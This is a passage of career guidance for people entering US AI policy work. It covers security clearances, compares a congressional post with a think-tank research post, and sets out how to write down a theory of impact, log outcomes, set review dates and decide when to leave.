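Many posts in defence, intelligence and the White House also require a security clearance. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* that an applicant must be a citizen and that a government agency has to sponsor them for a particular position, so nobody can get a clearance in advance. Current use of illegal drugs, including marijuana in states that allow it, is generally incompatible with a clearance. Past use doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant, and hiding it can be worse than admitting it. Dual citizenship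 doesn't disqualify an applicant in itself, although individual agencies may set stricter requirements.

The wait for a security clearance is long enough to matter on short timelines. Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the fastest 90 per cent of initial Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114. Someone who expects the decisive choices within three years would spend almost a fifth of that time waiting, unless the agency granted interim access.

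Waits for security clearances may get shorter. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the agency says its checks are getting faster, though a background investigation is only one of up to six steps in the clearance process. The agency also has a poor record with technology. EIN Presswire's *DoD Must Finish Long-Overdue Background Check IT System to Protect National Security* cites testimony that its new vetting system, due in 2019, is now expected in 2027 or the 2028 fiscal year. 80,000 Hours advises people to apply for cleared jobs at least nine months before they want to start.

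### Two offers compared

Suppose a recent graduate, an American citizen with some training in machine learning and no party ties, gets two job offers for January 2027. One is a correspondent's post with a House Democrat who sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles commercial AI regulation. The graduate would answer letters about technology and help the legislative assistant who covers it. The other offer is a two-year research post at a nonpartisan think tank, studying how governments should test advanced AI models. A donor concerned about catastrophic risk funds the post, and the supervisor says she briefs committee staff every month.

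| Criterion | Member's office | Think tank | Better offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on AI risk | About 5 hours a week | About 35 hours a week | Think tank |
| Lever | The member votes on bills in committee, but the correspondent is two or three levels below the member | No formal power; works through the supervisor's briefings | Unclear until somebody checks the briefings |
| Career capital | Knowledge of how bills move, and a credential that Washington values highly | Publications, expertise and a supervisor with contacts | Member's office |
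| Difference from the runner-up | Large in purpose, but with little freedom to act on it at first | Small in purpose, perhaps some in quality | Roughly equal at first |
| Contacts when a decision falls due | Many, nearly all in one party, with high turnover | Fewer, in both parties, and chosen for their work on AI | Depends on the date |
| Readiness for a window in the first two years | In the building, but busy with mail | Free to publish an analysis the same week | Think tank |
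| Later options | Tied to the Democrats | Open to both parties, but dependent on one grant | Think tank |

Counting the last column would be a mistake because the rows overlap and some matter far more than others. Time on AI risk and the strength of the lever matter most for the direct effect, while career capital and contacts matter most for the indirect one. If the supervisor's claim is correct, the think tank is the better choice for someone who thinks the main decisions will probably come by the end of 2029. On longer timelines, the member's office is better. 80,000 Hours thinks three years in Congress often signals more practical political knowledge than three years at a think tank.

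The order of the jobs also matters. Many junior congressional staff come from think tanks, so a graduate who starts in research can still move to Congress, possibly as a legislative assistant. This makes the think tank slightly less risky than it looks. The graduate's fit could outweigh all these considerations, since someone who hates writing alone will produce poor research however much time they have.

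A few facts would change the choice. If the member were Lori Trahan, who is rewriting the main federal bill on advanced AI, even a correspondent would be close to an important decision. The same would be true if the legislative assistant for technology were leaving in the spring and the chief of staff were willing to let the newcomer cover AI. The think tank would look much worse if its briefings were held twice a year instead of monthly, or if nobody could name an official who had used one of its papers. A fellowship that placed the graduate in a legislative assistant's role would probably be better than both offers.

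The graduate can find out most of this by asking. People who recently left each job can say how they spent their last month there, what they do now, and whether anything they wrote changed a text. Current staff may know how much freedom juniors have, which varies a lot between offices and is hard to research any other way. 80,000 Hours says that 20 to 30 informal conversations is not unusual for someone trying to enter a new part of Washington. Five well-chosen conversations would answer most of the open questions in the table.

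### Writing the theory down

Whichever offer the graduate accepts, they should write down before the first day how the job is supposed to reduce risk. One paragraph is enough if it names a decision, the people who will make it, a date, and what would count as failure. For the think-tank post it might read:

> By the end of 2028, Congress will probably decide whether developers must let outsiders test their most capable models before release. Staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee will write much of the House text. This job helps if those staff use its research to define which models the rule covers and what happens after a bad test result. The job has failed if, by June 2028, nobody drafting a bill has asked for or used the research.

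One reason to write down the prediction about Congress is that it may be wrong. If the decision moves to California or the White House, the graduate can see that the plan no longer fits. A plan to "build expertise and be ready to help" would fit any outcome, so the graduate couldn't use it to tell when to reconsider.

The paragraph for the correspondent's post would have more steps. The graduate would name the post they hope to hold next, such as legislative assistant for technology by January 2029, and then the decision they could influence from it. They should also explain why they would act differently there from whoever would otherwise get the job. People in either post can share the paragraph with only one or two people they trust to object.

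No study has tested whether people who write such paragraphs achieve more. The method uses the logic of contribution analysis and process tracing, which evaluators normally apply after a campaign has ended. Writing the claim first makes it harder to say later that whatever happened was the aim, but whether this helps an individual career is a matter of judgement.

### Recording what happened to the work

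A log of outputs should also record what happened to each one. "Wrote a memo on testing" records only effort, but adding "Sent the memo to a committee aide on 4 March; she asked two questions; the draft of 20 April uses its definition" gives evidence that somebody used it. The log should also record who else was pushing for the same thing, since other groups may have sent the same definition that week.

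A dispute over the campaign group ControlAI shows why the second column has to be specific. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, the person who devised the group's plan for approaching lawmakers reports that it briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year and that 112 supported its campaign on extinction risk. A commenter counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 and looked up five at random. One had given a speech about superintelligence. For the others, the commenter found either nothing about AI or remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and data centres. The plan's originator pointed to two House of Lords debates in January 2026, but the commenter was unimpressed because the Lords debate several subjects every working day.

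Five is a tiny sample, but the signatures do show that lawmakers will put their names to the subject, which other experts had apparently doubted. They don't show that any signatory treats AI risk as a priority. Both sides could have agreed in advance on what would count as evidence of that, such as an amendment or a question to a minister. The originator similarly describes the goal as a series of publicly verifiable political actions of increasing difficulty and importance. An individual can grade their own log in the same way, from "someone read it" to "someone repeated it", "it changed a draft" and "the change became law".

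The log should also include failed proposals. An aide who records only the clauses that survived will overrate their own judgement and won't notice if, say, every proposal they sent after the committee published its draft failed. Congressional aides and civil servants have to leave out confidential material and follow their office's rules on records. A private note that an idea "went into the second draft" is usually enough.

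The people who made the decision often know things the log doesn't record, but they may be too polite to say them. Asking "Was my memo helpful?" invites a yes, so it is better to ask what they relied on and see whether the memo comes up. Asking what they would have done without it gets closer to the counterfactual effect, though people are often wrong about that. A colleague or former aide may get a franker answer, particularly once the bill is finished. A correspondent can ask the legislative director the same questions about the correspondent's own work.

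### Dates for indirect benefits

Indirect benefits are harder to check because they can always be said to lie in the future. Each one therefore needs a date by which some sign of it should be visible. These are possible entries for the correspondent:

| Claimed benefit | Sign to look for | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how policy gets made | Can explain why two AI proposals stalled, and a senior colleague agrees | 6 months |
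| A useful network | Three people outside the office have asked for help on AI or passed on a draft without being prompted | 12 months |
| Expertise | Another office has called with a question about AI | 15 months |
| Promotion | Holds a post with AI among its duties | 24 months |
| A network that lasts | At least half of the first year's useful contacts still have relevant jobs and reply | 36 months |

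The promotion date has some support, since 80,000 Hours says strong performers can move from an internship to an influential post in two to three years. The other dates and thresholds are judgements, and someone who knows the office should adjust them.

Missing a target date is evidence that a career path is less promising. As a rough illustration, suppose that 70 per cent of people on a promising path would hold an AI post after two years, compared with 30 per cent of people on a poor one. Someone who started with even odds that their path was promising should lower that chance to 30 per cent if they have no such post by then. Ten years without a major policy win would change their estimate less, given the odds used earlier for good and poor advocates. Early signs are therefore worth tracking, but only if they are connected to later influence. For example, an aide could collect 300 business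 cards in the first 12 months without getting any closer to influencing a decision.

### When to leave

Before starting, the graduate should also write down the conditions for leaving, because by the review in January 2029 they will have absorbed two years of the office's habits. Comparing the job with the original paragraph at least forces the graduate to explain any change of aim.

Conditions for leaving should be based on what a good job should provide within two years, not on whether there has been a major win. On the odds used earlier, 90 per cent of good advocates would have no major win by then and would have to leave. The correspondent might decide to leave after missing two dates in a row, or if AI takes up less than a tenth of the week after 18 months and nobody will say when that will change. The researcher might leave if a year of papers has not reached anyone who drafts policy.

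An aide should consider leaving immediately if their member decides to lead the effort to ban safety testing, unless there is a realistic chance of changing the member's mind. Evidence that the work is doing harm is another reason to consider leaving immediately, and 80,000 Hours asks people in government to stay open to changing course if they find it. Exhaustion is a third reason, and it tends to get worse when people have persuaded themselves that the world depends on their staying.

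*Policy career planning in the age of imminent* recommends planning a few months at a time because the situation in AI changes so quickly. That is a good interval for rereading the paragraph and checking whether the decision, the decision maker and the date still look right, but it is too short for judging the job. An aide who moved that often would never hold a portfolio long enough for anyone to trust them with a bill. A full review once a year is more realistic, with an extra one after an election or a major change in AI policy.

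The job-holder shouldn't review the choice alone. A friend outside the office can keep a copy of the paragraph and the conditions for leaving, and ask each January which dates have passed.
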